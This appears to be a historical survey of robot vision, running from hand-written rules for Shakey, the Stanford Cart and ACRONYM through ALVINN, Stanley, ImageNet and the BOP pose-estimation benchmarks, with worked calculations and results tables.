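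Hart and colleagues wrote rules for an uncluttered office. Under these rules, a chair has a horizontal seat about 18 inches high, in tan or grey. A table top is horizontal, 20 to 36 inches high, and buff or grey. A telephone is black and stands on a table. To find the telephone, the program would compare searching for it directly with first finding a larger object. It would estimate the value of this detour by multiplying how easy the larger object is to find by how much finding it would help. If a table scores 0.9 for ease and 0.8 for help, the detour is worth 0.72, so the program would choose it over a direct search worth 0.3.

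In their worked example, the program first looks for a dark grey desk top and fails. It then finds the floor and searches for a horizontal surface 30 inches above it. The surface it finds is the wrong colour for the desk but matches a table, which the program confirms by finding legs. It then searches the table top for something black, checks its shape and looks for the dial. The authors joke that the search takes so long that the caller has hung up.

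This was a design with made-up numbers, which Hart and colleagues hoped to implement the following year, so it is not evidence that the method worked. It makes better use of context than Shakey's object finder, but its rules are just as closely tied to one place. Hart and colleagues recognised that colour would be less useful if telephones came in several colours. They planned for the program to prompt a person for more information whenever it failed or encountered a new object, so someone would have had to keep extending the rules.

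The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California was working towards a robot for Mars, where the surroundings could not be prepared for it, but its test robot was to work indoors. *Scene Analysis for a Breadboard Mars Robot Functioning in an Indoor Environment* (Levine, 1973) describes a planned laboratory with uniformly painted walls, floor and ceiling, and high-contrast rocks.

Levine's program separated rocks from floor by brightness. It divided a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels into 256 blocks, counted the pixels at each brightness level in each block, and looked for the peak that belonged to the floor. It then removed every pixel within two standard deviations of that peak, which is about 95% of the floor's pixels if their brightness follows a bell curve. Finally, it erased the small specks that remained.

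The program isolated the rocks well in a high-contrast photograph of a sidewalk. It had much more difficulty with a low-contrast indoor picture. Two floodlamps lit the room, so some parts of the floor were shadowed from one lamp, some from the other, and some from both. The program couldn't reliably tell the resulting peaks apart. It left shadows attached to several rocks, broke two rocks into pieces and lost a large part of another. Levine stated that the approach was "not extensible to outdoor scenes", by which he meant natural ground like the Californian desert.

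### The Stanford Cart

Hans Moravec tried to do without painted boxes and a stored map. His *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* describes a cart that had to find obstacles entirely from television pictures and steer around them. The camera slid along a 52 cm track and took nine pictures, one every 6.5 cm. In the middle picture, the program picked about 30 small patches that it should be able to recognise in the others.

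To choose a patch, the program summed the squared differences between neighbouring pixels in each of four directions and used the smallest sum as the patch's score. A blank surface scores zero, and so does a straight edge that runs in one of the four directions, because brightness doesn't change along the edge. Corners and detailed textures score high because brightness there changes in every direction.

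Any two of the nine pictures make a stereo pair, so there are 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairs, each giving an estimate of the patch's distance. The program represented each estimate as a bell curve. Pairs taken farther apart were more precise, so their curves were narrower, and better matches got curves with more area. The program then added the curves and took the highest peak as the distance, or discarded the patch if that peak was too low.

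This voting system could tolerate many bad matches. If the program matches a patch correctly in only three of the other eight pictures, those three and the middle picture form six pairs whose distance estimates agree. The wrong matches usually produce distances that disagree with each other, so the six correct estimates form the highest peak. Moravec found that two or three correct matches were usually enough, and the method made very few errors.

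The Cart then moved about 75 cm, stopped and took nine more pictures. Its motion could differ from the command by about 20%, so the program had to work out how far it had gone by finding the same patches again. It matched each patch only once, between the old middle picture and the new one, so this step had no voting. As a check, the program compared the distances between patches, which shouldn't change when only the Cart moves, and deleted any patch that disagreed with most of the others.

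Each step took 10 to 15 minutes, and a course of about 20 metres took around five hours. In the final week of testing, Moravec recorded three long runs and two short ones.

| Run | Result |
|---|---|
| First long indoor run | The Cart steered around a chair, a 20-sided cardboard solid and a cardboard tree. After about 16 m it met a cluttered wall and backed up several times, because someone had mistakenly placed its destination behind the wall. |
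| Second long indoor run | It got around the first of two rows of obstacles and lined up with a narrow gap in the second. The run ended there because the battery was low and other people were using the computer. |
| Two short indoor runs | The program failed to detect a cardboard tree, and both runs ended early. |
| Long outdoor run | The program lost track of the Cart's position. After a restart the Cart hit the 20-sided solid, and later it narrowly missed a cardboard tree. |

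In the short runs, the first row contained a chair, a real cypress in a pot and the cardboard tree. The program detected the chair at once and the cypress after the second move. It never detected the cardboard tree, and planned a path that would have hit it. Moravec put a chair just in front of the cardboard tree, and the next run succeeded.

The program missed the white cardboard objects about half the time but never missed a chair. It usually tracked five to ten patches on a chair and at most four on the cardboard. It did worse with the cardboard at close range. At 10 to 15 metres, the cardboard's outline stood out against a background that hardly changed between pictures. Close up, the background shifted rapidly behind the outline, and the cardboard's blank surface had no features to match.

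Sunlight caused more trouble in the outdoor run. Shadows moved by up to half a metre between steps, and the program often chose their sharp edges as patches to track. The 20-sided solid's white cardboard was so bright that when the solid filled a tenth of the view, the camera circuit reduced its sensitivity until the background looked almost completely black. At nearly every step, the program underestimated how far the Cart had moved, so the same obstacles appeared in several places on its map and seemed to block a clear path. Moravec restarted the program to erase the map, but the new map left out the solid four metres ahead, and the Cart hit it. He moved the solid out of the way by hand and let the run continue.

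Moravec called his cardboard shapes "a terrible mistake", but Roberts and the Shakey team had used plain, flat-sided solids to make vision easier. Shakey's programs searched for even surfaces with clear boundaries, so texture interfered with them, while the Cart's program needed texture and could not detect even surfaces. This suggests that no scene is simple for every program. Each rule worked when the room satisfied its assumption, and the builders usually made sure it did, for example by painting a wall or putting a chair in front of a cardboard tree.

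### What a few runs can prove

These reports are most useful for explaining particular failures, because the builders could inspect what their programs had calculated. Moravec found that before each collision, the nine pictures had given correct distances for a few points on the obstacle, but the later check between steps had discarded those points. If the path planner had kept them, the Cart would have avoided the obstacle, though it would occasionally have swerved when nothing was there. He also changed the program to use the motors' predicted movement when rejecting bad matches. When he replayed the pictures from the outdoor run, almost all the position errors disappeared.

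The blank cardboard was only part of the problem, because some of the failures came from mistakes that Moravec could fix. But he tested the second fix on the same pictures that had exposed the fault. That is good evidence that he found the cause, but much weaker evidence that the program would work on another day.

We can learn very little about reliability from so few runs. If we count the two long indoor runs as successes and the two short ones as failures, and assume all four were independent and equally difficult, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 93%. The runs weren't really independent, since Moravec changed the obstacles after seeing what went wrong. The one outdoor run shows that sunlight could defeat the program, but a single run isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

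These reports also don't prove that hand-written vision was bound to fail in ordinary places. Nobody tested a learned program in the same rooms, and better rules might have handled more of the difficulties. The builders chose what to report, but they were frank about their failures and had little reason to invent them, so the reported failures are probably more trustworthy than the successes.

Slow computers caused much of the difficulty. A machine 1,000 times faster would have cut a 15-minute step to 0.9 seconds, and a shadow that moved half a metre would have moved half a millimetre. Slowness also limited testing. The computer was free enough for the Cart only on some nights between 2 and 6 a.m. and on some weekend mornings, and the Cart's battery lasted five hours at most. The complete system was ready two weeks before the laboratory had to move, and Moravec spent the first week fixing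 bugs. With a faster computer, he might well have found his simple fixes before the final runs. Low-resolution pictures also limited Shakey, and Duda blamed them for poor results in a complicated corridor scene.

Other failures had little to do with computer speed. A faster computer would still have raised the false alarm about the floor tiles, and it couldn't have restored the background that the Cart's camera had turned black or created texture on white cardboard. More computing power would have allowed more elaborate rules, but someone would still have had to think of them and find out where they failed. In the 1980s, computers became fast enough to guide a vehicle while it was moving, and researchers could try their rules on real roads.

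## Case reports: the move outdoors and the first learned vision, 1980 to 2007

Outdoors, a robot builder couldn't repaint the objects or choose lamps that removed the shadows. Many vision researchers responded by writing much more knowledge about ordinary scenes into their programs. Others looked for tasks that needed less knowledge, and a few had their programs learn from examples.

### Rules for natural scenes

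*Analysis of Natural Scenes* (Ohlander, 1975) describes an early plan for knowledge-based vision at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). Separate "knowledge sources", each covering one subject such as shadows, would propose and test interpretations in a shared database.

Ohlander's program divided a picture into regions. It described each pixel with nine numbers, including its hue and intensity. For each of the nine, it counted how many pixels had each value and looked for a clear peak in the counts. In a photograph of a house, the blue sky might form a peak in hue. The program would cut out the sky and start again on the largest region left, where a smaller peak, such as the roof's, might now stand out. It divided six scenes, from a simple room to the Pittsburgh skyline, but Ohlander called his methods for finding heavily textured areas "very crude".

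He also wrote rules for shadows. A shadowed region had to touch a lit part of the same surface, resemble it in some property, usually hue, and differ in another, usually intensity. The assumption about hue is sensible but only approximately true. Pomerleau (1992) found in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* that shaded ground, which is lit mainly by the sky, looks bluer than sunlit ground.

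At the University of Massachusetts, Allen Hanson and Edward Riseman built VISIONS, a program that interpreted photographs of outdoor scenes such as houses. Its rules for an object combined colour, texture, shape and position. A rule for grass might favour rough green regions low in the picture. Once the program had found a likely roof, it could look for a wall below it.

ACRONYM, which Rodney Brooks built at Stanford around 1980, relied on geometry. The user described an object as a set of solid parts and gave a range for each dimension. The program worked out what outlines the parts should make and searched for them in aerial photographs of airports. If the camera is 1,000 to 1,200 m up and has a focal length of 600 pixels, the pinhole formula implies that a 60 m fuselage should appear as a strip 30 to 36 pixels long. If the program finds a strip of 33 pixels, the camera must be about 1,090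 m up, so a 30 m wing should cover 16 or 17 pixels. But if glare breaks the outline of the fuselage in two, the first match fails and the program can't use its description of the wings.

Adding rules for exceptions tended to create new exceptions. If a programmer changes the rule for grass to accept brown, to allow for a dry summer, it will also accept bare soil. Separating soil from dry grass then takes another rule, perhaps about texture, which may fail when the ground is wet. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain or low sun, make 1,024 combinations, and a rule that works in each condition alone may fail when two occur together.

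Brooks (1985), in *A Mobile Robot Project*, wrote that most AI systems built in laboratories were "extremely fragile" and that a stranger could usually make one fail within minutes. He expected robust versions to need roughly ten times as many rules. His example was R1, a commercial program for configuring computers, which had grown from 777 rules to 3,303. R1 had nothing to do with vision, so its growth is only a rough guide to how many rules a scene interpreter would have needed.

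### Rules that suit one place

Ian Horswill accepted that his rules would work only in certain places and chose them to fit one place. His robot Polly gave simple tours of the seventh floor of MIT's AI laboratory and cost less than $20,000 to build. In *Specialization of Perceptual Processes*, Horswill (1994) treats the robot's task and surroundings as "positive resources" for the designer.

Polly's program shared two assumptions with Shakey's, that the floor was even and that objects stood on it. It searched each column of the image from the bottom up until it met a texture or edge, and treated a higher edge as a more distant obstacle. Polly could then choose a direction by comparing the room on each side, without calculating distances in metres.

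Unlike Shakey's builders, Horswill left the floor as it was, a plain carpet. Polly was also much faster than the Stanford Cart, driving at up to a metre per second. It ran for hours a day for more than a year and occasionally crashed into walls. This was far more testing than Moravec could do, although nearly all of it was in one building.

Horswill also had a way to predict where such a robot would fail. He started from a more general vision system and simplified it step by step, recording the assumption behind each step. For example, height in the image can replace distance if objects rest on a flat floor, and finding edges can replace recognising obstacles if the carpet is plain. Anyone who wants to use the robot elsewhere can check these assumptions first. A patterned carpet would defeat the robot, and a sharp-edged patch of sunlight might too. Horswill discusses shadows among the robot's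 limitations.

The early rules of RoboCup, a robot soccer competition first held in 1997, simplified vision by fixing the colours in advance. The ball was orange, the field was green, and one goal was blue and the other yellow. A program could look up each pixel's colour in a table and treat the largest orange patch as the ball. This let teams concentrate on movement and tactics, but they had to adjust their tables when the lighting changed, and a program could mistake an orange shirt at the edge of the field for the ball.

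### Doing without a detailed model

After ACRONYM, Brooks moved to MIT and turned against detailed models of the world. His 1985 paper objects to programs that describe a room as a set of flat surfaces. A slight change in position or light can change which surfaces are found, so the program can't match the new description to the old one. He also objects to maps that give everything a position in one fixed coordinate system. The French robot Hilaire had a laser range finder, wheel sensors and infrared beacons, but errors still built up. Its program eventually had to break mapped objects into pieces and shift the pieces to keep the map consistent.

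Brooks proposed building the robot's control program in layers. A simple layer would keep the robot from hitting things, and later layers would add abilities such as exploring. If a later layer failed, the robot would still avoid obstacles. In most robots of the time, each program depended on the output of the one before, so a single error could stop everything. The 1985 paper describes algorithms that Brooks had not yet implemented.

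At that stage he still wanted the robot to build a map, though a looser one based on landmarks. By 1991 he was arguing that a robot should do without a central model and use the world as its own model. To check whether a chair is in the way, the robot can look again and get an up-to-date answer.

This works well for avoiding chairs, but many useful jobs require the robot to recognise a particular object or place. Brooks himself gave the example in 1985 of a household robot whose owner tells it never to enter a certain room before 10 a.m. To obey, the robot has to remember the room and recognise it later, perhaps from another door and in different light. Even Polly, which Horswill built under Brooks's supervision, stored descriptions of landmarks to tell where it was. Following Brooks's argument removed unnecessary modelling from simple jobs, but it did not solve object or place recognition.

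### Following a few features of the road

Ernst Dickmanns and his group in Munich took a middle course. Their van's program kept a small model of the road and the vehicle's motion instead of describing the whole scene. It tracked a few features the programmers had chosen, such as painted lines, and used the model to predict where those features would appear in the next image.

At 60 mph, a van moves about 2.1 m between images taken 12.5 times a second. If it points one degree off the lane's direction, it drifts sideways by less than 4 cm in that time. The program therefore needs to search only a narrow strip around the line's predicted position and can ignore a bright crack a metre away.

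It then combines the prediction with the measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement is more trustworthy. If the program predicts that the line is 1.04 m to the left, measures 1.20 m, and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 1.09 m. One bad measurement has a limited effect, and the next image helps correct it.

According to Pomerleau, the van reached about 60 mph and drove 12 miles on a newly paved and painted stretch of autobahn closed to other traffic. This was impressive for a 1980s computer, but the road suited the program very well. Dickmanns himself wrote that highway driving "put relatively low requirements on image processing".

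### ALVINN: learning to steer from a driver

At CMU, Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network that learned its own features. His system, ALVINN, steered a converted Chevrolet van called the Navlab. *ALVINN* describes the first version, which had 1,217 inputs: 960 from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, 256 from a laser range finder, and one that indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 units in a middle layer, which fed 46 outputs, 45 of which represented different steering directions.

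Pomerleau trained this network on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. The van then followed a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. A hand-written program at CMU drove the same path about as accurately and twice as fast, but it had taken many months to develop and tune, while ALVINN trained in half an hour. That half hour doesn't include writing the program that drew the artificial roads. When those roads curved less than the real one, the network made mistakes at sharp bends.

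Pomerleau then switched to real images. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he describes a network that learns while a person drives, using the camera image as the input and the driver's steering as the correct answer. Later networks used only the camera's 960 inputs, with four or five units in the middle and 30 outputs, for a total of between 4,000 and 5,000 weights.

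The main difficulty was that a good driver stays near the centre of the road, so the network never sees how to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau solved this by shifting each image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 25 cm. This gave 15 examples from one image. He also changed the correct steering direction for each. Suppose the van appears to be 1 m to the right of the centre of a straight road and should be back at the centre 7 m ahead, the distance he used in the first version. It has to follow a circle of radius

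r = (7² + 1²)/(2 × 1) = 25 m

to the left. The shifting method assumes that the ground is flat, so a tree in the image would lean unrealistically.

A long straight stretch could also make the network lose its ability to turn. To prevent this, the program kept 200 examples and replaced 15 of them each time a new image arrived. It removed the 10 that the network already handled best and five others at random. The random removals gradually cleared out examples in which the driver had steered badly. After about 50 rounds, or five minutes of driving at 4 mph, the network could steer by itself.

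ALVINN learned different features for different roads. On highways, its middle units responded to the painted lines, and on narrow roads they responded to road edges or road-shaped areas. It could follow a track of two wheel ruts with grass between them. Programs that separated "road" pixels from "grass" pixels had trouble there because the road contained grass. ALVINN learned in about three minutes to drive on a winding bicycle path 2.9 m wide, where the van had about 17 cm to spare on each side. A network trained there in one kind of weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy) could also drive in the other two.

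Snow reversed the contrast in ALVINN's images, where the path was normally brighter than the ground beside it. A network trained only in snow or only without it couldn't drive in the other condition, which is a clear early case of distribution shift. Pomerleau trained one network to handle both, but he generally preferred to train a separate network for each kind of road or weather and have another program choose between them. The first version also had trouble at forks, where it could favour both branches at once and swing between them.

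Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, explains that ALVINN could steer erratically when a car passed on the highway, because a four-minute training session included few or no passing cars. He added artificial versions of such rare sights to the training images. After two miles of training, ALVINN then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 mph on an old highway open to traffic, and 14 cars passed without disturbing it. The run ended when the road's width changed and the safety driver had to take over.

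The best comparison between ALVINN and hand-written vision comes from the Navlab. ALVINN drove the van at its maximum speed of 20 mph, more than twice as fast as any other program using sensors had driven it, partly because such a small network could process 25 images a second. Pomerleau also compared ALVINN with Dickmanns's hand-written program, which was slightly faster on highways. But ALVINN drove on more kinds of road than competing programs, and adapting it to a new one took minutes of driving instead of a new set of rules. It did much worse when conditions changed after training, as the snow and the change in road width show.

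### Lasers and probability

Other robot builders reduced the ambiguity of images by measuring distance directly with lasers. These measurements still contained errors, and Brooks objected, among other things, that Hilaire's program always had to allow for the worst case. If a robot makes 100 moves, each with an error of up to 1 cm, its position could be wrong by a metre. But independent random errors partly cancel, so if each is typically about 1 cm, the total is typically about √100 × 1 cm = 10 cm. A program that treats errors probabilistically can therefore use measurements that would be useless under worst-case limits.

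The Grand Challenge was a desert race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the US military research agency. In 2004, 15 vehicles started and none completed more than 5% of the 142-mile course. In 2005, 23 started and five finished. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the winner, a Volkswagen Touareg from Stanford that took just under seven hours. DARPA gave each team the route as a list of 2,935 points with speed limits, so the vehicles mainly had to find the road and avoid obstacles.

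Stanley had five lasers on its roof. At first, its program marked a patch of ground as an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than 15 cm. This failed badly because its estimate of the car's tilt was often slightly wrong. At 30 m, an error of half a degree shifts a point's measured height by 26 cm. On the team's test data, the program marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles, and these errors could force the car off the road.

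The team noticed that the error grew with the time between two laser scans. They modelled its variance as proportional to that time, so a gap 100 times as long makes the typical error 10 times as large. Suppose the typical error is 2 cm for two scans taken almost together and 20 cm for two taken much further apart in time. A measured step of 26 cm is almost certainly real in the first case but may well be an error in the second.

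To set the thresholds, a person drove the car over safe ground. The program treated the ground under the car as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles, then adjusted the thresholds to fit. False obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002% on separate test data. The share of the side strips marked as obstacles stayed almost the same, at 22.0% compared with 22.6%, which suggests that the program hadn't just stopped detecting obstacles. The evidence is rough, because most of the ground in those strips was flat and drivable. *Probabilistic Terrain Analysis For High-Speed Desert Driving* (Thrun, Montemerlo and Aron, 2006) reports nearly 100% accuracy in identifying obstacles at up to 35 mph.

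### How Stanley's camera learned from its lasers

The lasers could detect obstacles only up to about 22 m ahead, which was enough for 25 mph. The team thought Stanley would need 35 mph to complete the course in time, so it used a colour camera to look farther ahead. The program used ground that the lasers had just found to be safe, typically 10 to 20 m ahead, as examples of what drivable ground looked like at that moment. A fixed rule for road colour would have had to work across different surfaces, changing light and dust on the lens.

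The program summarised the colours of these pixels as a few bell curves in red, green and blue. Each had an average colour μ, a spread Σ (the covariance) and a count m of the pixels behind it. The program compared each new curve j with every curve i in its memory:

d = (μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ (Σᵢ + Σⱼ)⁻¹ (μᵢ − μⱼ)

This measures how far apart the two colours are relative to their spread. Suppose the memory contains tan dirt with an average of (150, 120, 90), based on 3,000 pixels. The new image gives (160, 126, 94), based on 1,000 pixels. If each colour varies independently with a variance of 100 in both curves, then

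d = (10² + 6² + 4²)/(100 + 100) = 0.76

If the threshold is 3, the program treats them as the same surface and merges them, weighting each by its count:

μ = (3,000 × (150, 120, 90) + 1,000 × (160, 126, 94))/4,000 = (152.5, 121.5, 91)

The count becomes 4,000, and the program then multiplies it by a number below 1. A factor of 0.9 reduces it to 3,600. Without this step, the count would grow throughout the race until new images had almost no effect. If the factor is 0.9 and each image adds 1,000 pixels, the count before each merger levels off at 9,000, so each new image has a weight of 10%.

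If the car then reaches grey pavement with an average of (100, 105, 110), the program stores it as a new curve, because its distance from the tan dirt is about 17, well over the threshold. If the memory is full, the new curve replaces the one with the lowest count. Finally, the program marks pixels in the rest of the image as drivable if they are close to any stored colour and belong to a region connected to the safe ground.

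At a qualifying event, this method adapted from pavement to grass in less than a second and still marked hay bales as obstacles. But until the car reached the grass, the program treated it as unsafe. The team therefore used the camera only to control speed. If the program found no clear path for the next 40 m, Stanley slowed to 25 mph and relied on its lasers. A vision error would usually slow the car, but wouldn't steer it into a ditch.

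Thrun and colleagues tested how much of the drivable ground the method found, using data from the 2004 course.

| Distance ahead | Flat desert roads | Mountain roads |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 90% | 88% |
| 20–35 m | 91% | 87% |
| 35–50 m | 88% | 80% |
| Over 50 m | 69% | 55% |

It marked 3.7% of undrivable ground as drivable on the flat roads and 2.6% on the mountain roads. These error rates would have been dangerous if the camera had steered the car, but they were low enough for deciding when to slow down.

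Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues (2006), in *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*, analysed the race logs and concluded that Stanley couldn't have driven fast enough to win without its camera. That is strong evidence that vision helped. Nobody ran the race with a fixed colour rule for comparison, so the case for learning rests mainly on how quickly the program adapted to surfaces and light that the designers of a fixed rule would have had to anticipate. The race conditions also helped Stanley considerably. Most obstacles on desert roads are at the sides, so it could avoid many of them by staying in the middle, and DARPA officials paused slower vehicles so that faster ones could pass. In 2007 DARPA added moving traffic, and CMU's car Boss won, with Stanford's Junior second.

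ALVINN and Stanley learned useful vision from very little data because they could get the right answers with little effort, ALVINN from a person's steering and Stanley from its lasers. Neither method would teach a kitchen robot to tell a mug from a bowl, since a laser measures the shapes of objects but does not identify them. People had to label pictures for that, and a program that could recognise thousands of kinds of object would need a very large number of labelled pictures.

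## Competitions and benchmarks: where learned vision overtook hand-written methods

The ImageNet project supplied labelled pictures on that scale. Its researchers collected photographs from the internet and paid people online to check what was in them. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest in which entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, such as "coffee mug" and "soup bowl". Each photograph had one official label, but a picture labelled "coffee mug" might also contain a soup bowl. A program could therefore make five guesses, and failed only if all five were wrong.

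A convolutional neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet competition. It had about 60 million weights and failed on 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The network learned its own features, while its main rivals used features that people had designed and learned only the last stage, choosing a category from those features.

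### From pixels to features

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. For example, a 3 by 3 filter in which every row is (−1, 0, 1) gives zero on an evenly bright patch. Where the left and middle columns have a brightness of 60 and the right column has 200, it gives 3 × (200 − 60) = 420, so this filter detects vertical edges. The Toronto network learned its weights through training, whereas Roberts chose the numbers in his edge finder himself. Many of the filters in the network's first layer also ended up responding to edges.

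The second layer applies its filters to the first layer's results. Suppose one filter adds the strengths of a nearby vertical edge and a nearby horizontal edge, then subtracts 600. Two edges of 420 give 240, but one edge alone gives −180, which the network replaces with zero. The filter therefore responds to corners and ignores single edges. Later layers can combine corners and curves into larger shapes, such as a rim or a handle. Nobody assigns the filters these roles, and many learned filters have no simple description.

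Filters in each successive layer also cover more of the image. If all the filters are 3 by 3, one in the second layer depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and one in the third on 7 by 7. The Toronto network had five convolutional layers, and some of them passed on only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, which made this area grow faster. Three more layers turned the result into a score for each category.

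People still supplied one important assumption, that a mug's edge should look the same in the top left of the picture as in the bottom right. This assumption allows the network to use the same filter everywhere, which greatly reduces the number of weights. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights, while connecting every pixel of a 224 by 224 image to every pixel of an output the same size would take about 2.5 billion.

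The contest tested only whether a program could name what was in a photograph. Hand-written methods stayed ahead for several more years at finding an object's pose.

### The Amazon picking competitions

*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2015 contest in which robots took products from a warehouse shelf. The teams knew all 25 products in advance. Each robot received a list of what was in every bin, then had 20 minutes to pick 12 items without human help. Picking an item that was alone in its bin earned 10 points, and picking one that shared its bin with two or more others earned 20. Removing the wrong item lost the team 12 points. The maximum score was 190.

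A team from the Technical University of Berlin won with 148 points, picking ten correct items and one wrong one. MIT came second with 88 points, and the third-place team scored 35. Half of the 26 teams scored zero or less, or never attempted a run. Together, the teams picked 36 correct items, an average of fewer than two each. The winner's ten out of 12 would be far too low for a warehouse, where robots now pick more than 99% of items correctly.

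When Correll and colleagues asked the teams to rank six parts of the job by difficulty, perception ranked hardest, averaging 4.52 out of 6, just ahead of grasping at 4.36. Nine teams said they lacked computer vision skills, more than for any other skill. Most of the sensors failed on a pencil cup made of black wire mesh. The rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag, which greatly changed how it looked, and the crayon box came in two designs. The organisers let teams choose which version they wanted, which a real warehouse wouldn't do.

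Two thirds of the teams recognised products at least partly by colour. The Berlin team combined colour, edges and height in a program tailored to this contest. The team also used a suction gripper, which needs only one good patch of surface, so its success wasn't due to vision alone. Groups with a strong record in computer vision did no better than the others.

Neural networks took over in the next two contests. In 2016 Team Delft, from the Netherlands, won with a network that found each product in the image, followed by a geometric method that fitted a stored 3D model to the depth readings. In 2017 teams first saw half the products less than an hour before a run. The Australian Centre for Robotic Vision won with a robot called Cartman. Team members photographed each new product in a few poses and briefly retrained a segmentation network already trained on the others. The tasks and scoring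 changed every year, so the scores can't measure how much vision improved. But the use of new products does show what organisers thought had become possible, because the 2015 winner's tailored program would have been of little use for products its builders had never seen.

### BOP: measuring an object's pose

A picking contest tests the gripper, the arm and the vision program together, whereas BOP, the Benchmark for 6D Object Pose Estimation, tests only whether a program can find an object's pose. *BOP* (Hodaň, Michel and colleagues, 2018) compared 15 methods on images from a depth camera. Each method was given a 3D model or pictures of the object beforehand and told which object to look for. The best method, which used hand-designed geometric features, found 74.6% of the poses. The best learned method, which used decision trees, found 55.4%, and one that used a neural network to describe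 patches of the image found 37.0%.

The winner matched pairs of points on an object's surface. For each pair, it recorded the distance between the points and the angles of the surface at each one. These numbers don't change when the object turns. On a mug 8 cm wide, two points at the same height and 60 degrees apart around the side are always 4 cm apart. When the program finds such a pair in the depth readings, it votes for the poses that would put the mug's surface there. Votes from accidental matches scatter, while votes for the true pose pile up, much as in the Stanford Cart's program. The method needs no training images, and because it ignores colour, changes in lighting hardly affect it.

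Since 2019, BOP has used a stricter score that averages three measures. The one most relevant to grasping is the largest distance between any point on the model in its estimated pose and the same point in its true pose:

e = min_S max_x ‖P̂x − P̄Sx‖

Here P̂ is the estimated pose, P̄ the true pose, and x runs over the points of the model. S runs over the rotations that leave the object looking the same. A plain cup looks the same however far it turns around its axis, so errors in that rotation are ignored, but they count for a mug with a handle. Another measure compares only the visible surface, so a program isn't penalised for misjudging a handle hidden behind the mug. The third measures the error in pixels, which matters more for drawing graphics over a camera image than for grasping.

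A program gets partial credit for an imprecise pose. For the distance measure, BOP sets ten limits, from 5% to 50% of the object's diameter. For a mug 12 cm across at its longest, the limits are 6 mm, 12 mm and so on up to 60 mm. An error of 10 mm is within nine of the ten limits and earns 0.9. An error of 35 mm still earns 0.5, although it could easily make a gripper miss the handle. BOP averages these credits over all the objects and calls the result average recall, or AR. An AR of 80 therefore doesn't mean a robot could grasp 80% of the objects.

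A method's score also depends on the test. The point-pair method that had reached 74.6% in the first edition got an AR of 56.9 under the new rules and on partly different datasets. The new rules also required it to find every listed object in an image.

### Why networks overtook geometry in 2020

In 2020, five methods that used neural networks beat that score of 56.9, and the best, CosyPose, reached 69.8. Hodaň, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2020), in *BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization*, attribute much of the improvement to better synthetic training images.

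A network needs many pictures of each object in known poses, and measuring those poses by hand is slow. Researchers had therefore used computers to draw 3D models of the objects and pasted the resulting images onto photographs. The pasted objects didn't match the lighting in the photographs and cast no shadows. For the 2020 contest, the organisers provided 350,000 images made by ray tracing, which simulates the path of light through a scene. They used simulated physics to drop the models into a virtual box, so that the objects lay in natural piles and partly hid one another. They also varied the lamps and surface materials at random.

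The organisers then trained CosyPose on different kinds of image and tested it on real ones. The table gives its AR on three datasets: industrial parts without surface patterns (T-LESS), three objects in changing light (TUD-L) and household products (YCB-V).

| Training images | T-LESS | TUD-L | YCB-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models pasted onto photographs | 6.1 | 49.5 | 26.5 |
| Ray-traced scenes | 64.0 | 68.5 | 57.4 |
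| Ray-traced scenes and real photographs | 72.8 | 82.3 | 82.1 |

This is good evidence that realism mattered, because the pasted and ray-traced sets had the same number of images and showed the objects in the same poses. But a lack of realism doesn't fully explain the very low 6.1, because the score rose to 45.3 when the organisers gave the pasted parts random surface textures and made a million images instead of 50,000. Training on real photographs still improved results a good deal, especially for household products.

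The networks did not replace geometry entirely. CosyPose scored 63.7 from colour images alone and reached 69.8 only after a further step aligned each object model with the depth readings. The runner-up found each object with a network but worked out its pose from point pairs. On ITODD, a dataset of industrial parts that includes glossy ones, a hand-written point-pair method was still the best.

### Objects that were not in the training images

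By 2023 the best AR on objects seen in training had risen to 85.6. BOP then introduced a harder task, in which a program receives the 3D model of a new object and has five minutes on one graphics processor to prepare. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best AR on this task rose from 67.4 in 2023 to 82.1 in 2024, 3.5 points below the best for objects seen in training.

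The 2024 winner, FreeZeV2.1, combined learned features with geometry. It used a network pretrained on ordinary images to describe points in the picture and on the 3D model, then matched points with similar descriptions. It repeatedly calculated a pose from a few matches and kept the pose that best fit the rest. This took 24.9 seconds per image, while another method, Co-op, took 0.8 seconds and scored 75.9.

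The gap is much larger at an earlier stage, when the program has to find the new object in the image and draw a box around it. The best method for new objects had an average precision, a score that also counts false alarms, of 52.0, against 79.8 for familiar ones. Nguyen and colleagues call this stage the main bottleneck. *MR6D* (2025), a benchmark for mobile robots whose objects include shipping pallets, similarly found that pose methods carried over to some extent but still depended on how well a program had segmented the image.

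A household robot would rarely have a 3D model of its owner's mug. The 2024 challenge included a task in which programs had to find the pose of new objects, given only a video of each one. Nobody entered it, probably because of the short deadline and the extra work, so its difficulty wasn't measured that year. Methods that had 3D models scored lower on the new datasets made for this task, with one falling from 50.4 to 31.2.

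### The 2025 bin-picking challenge

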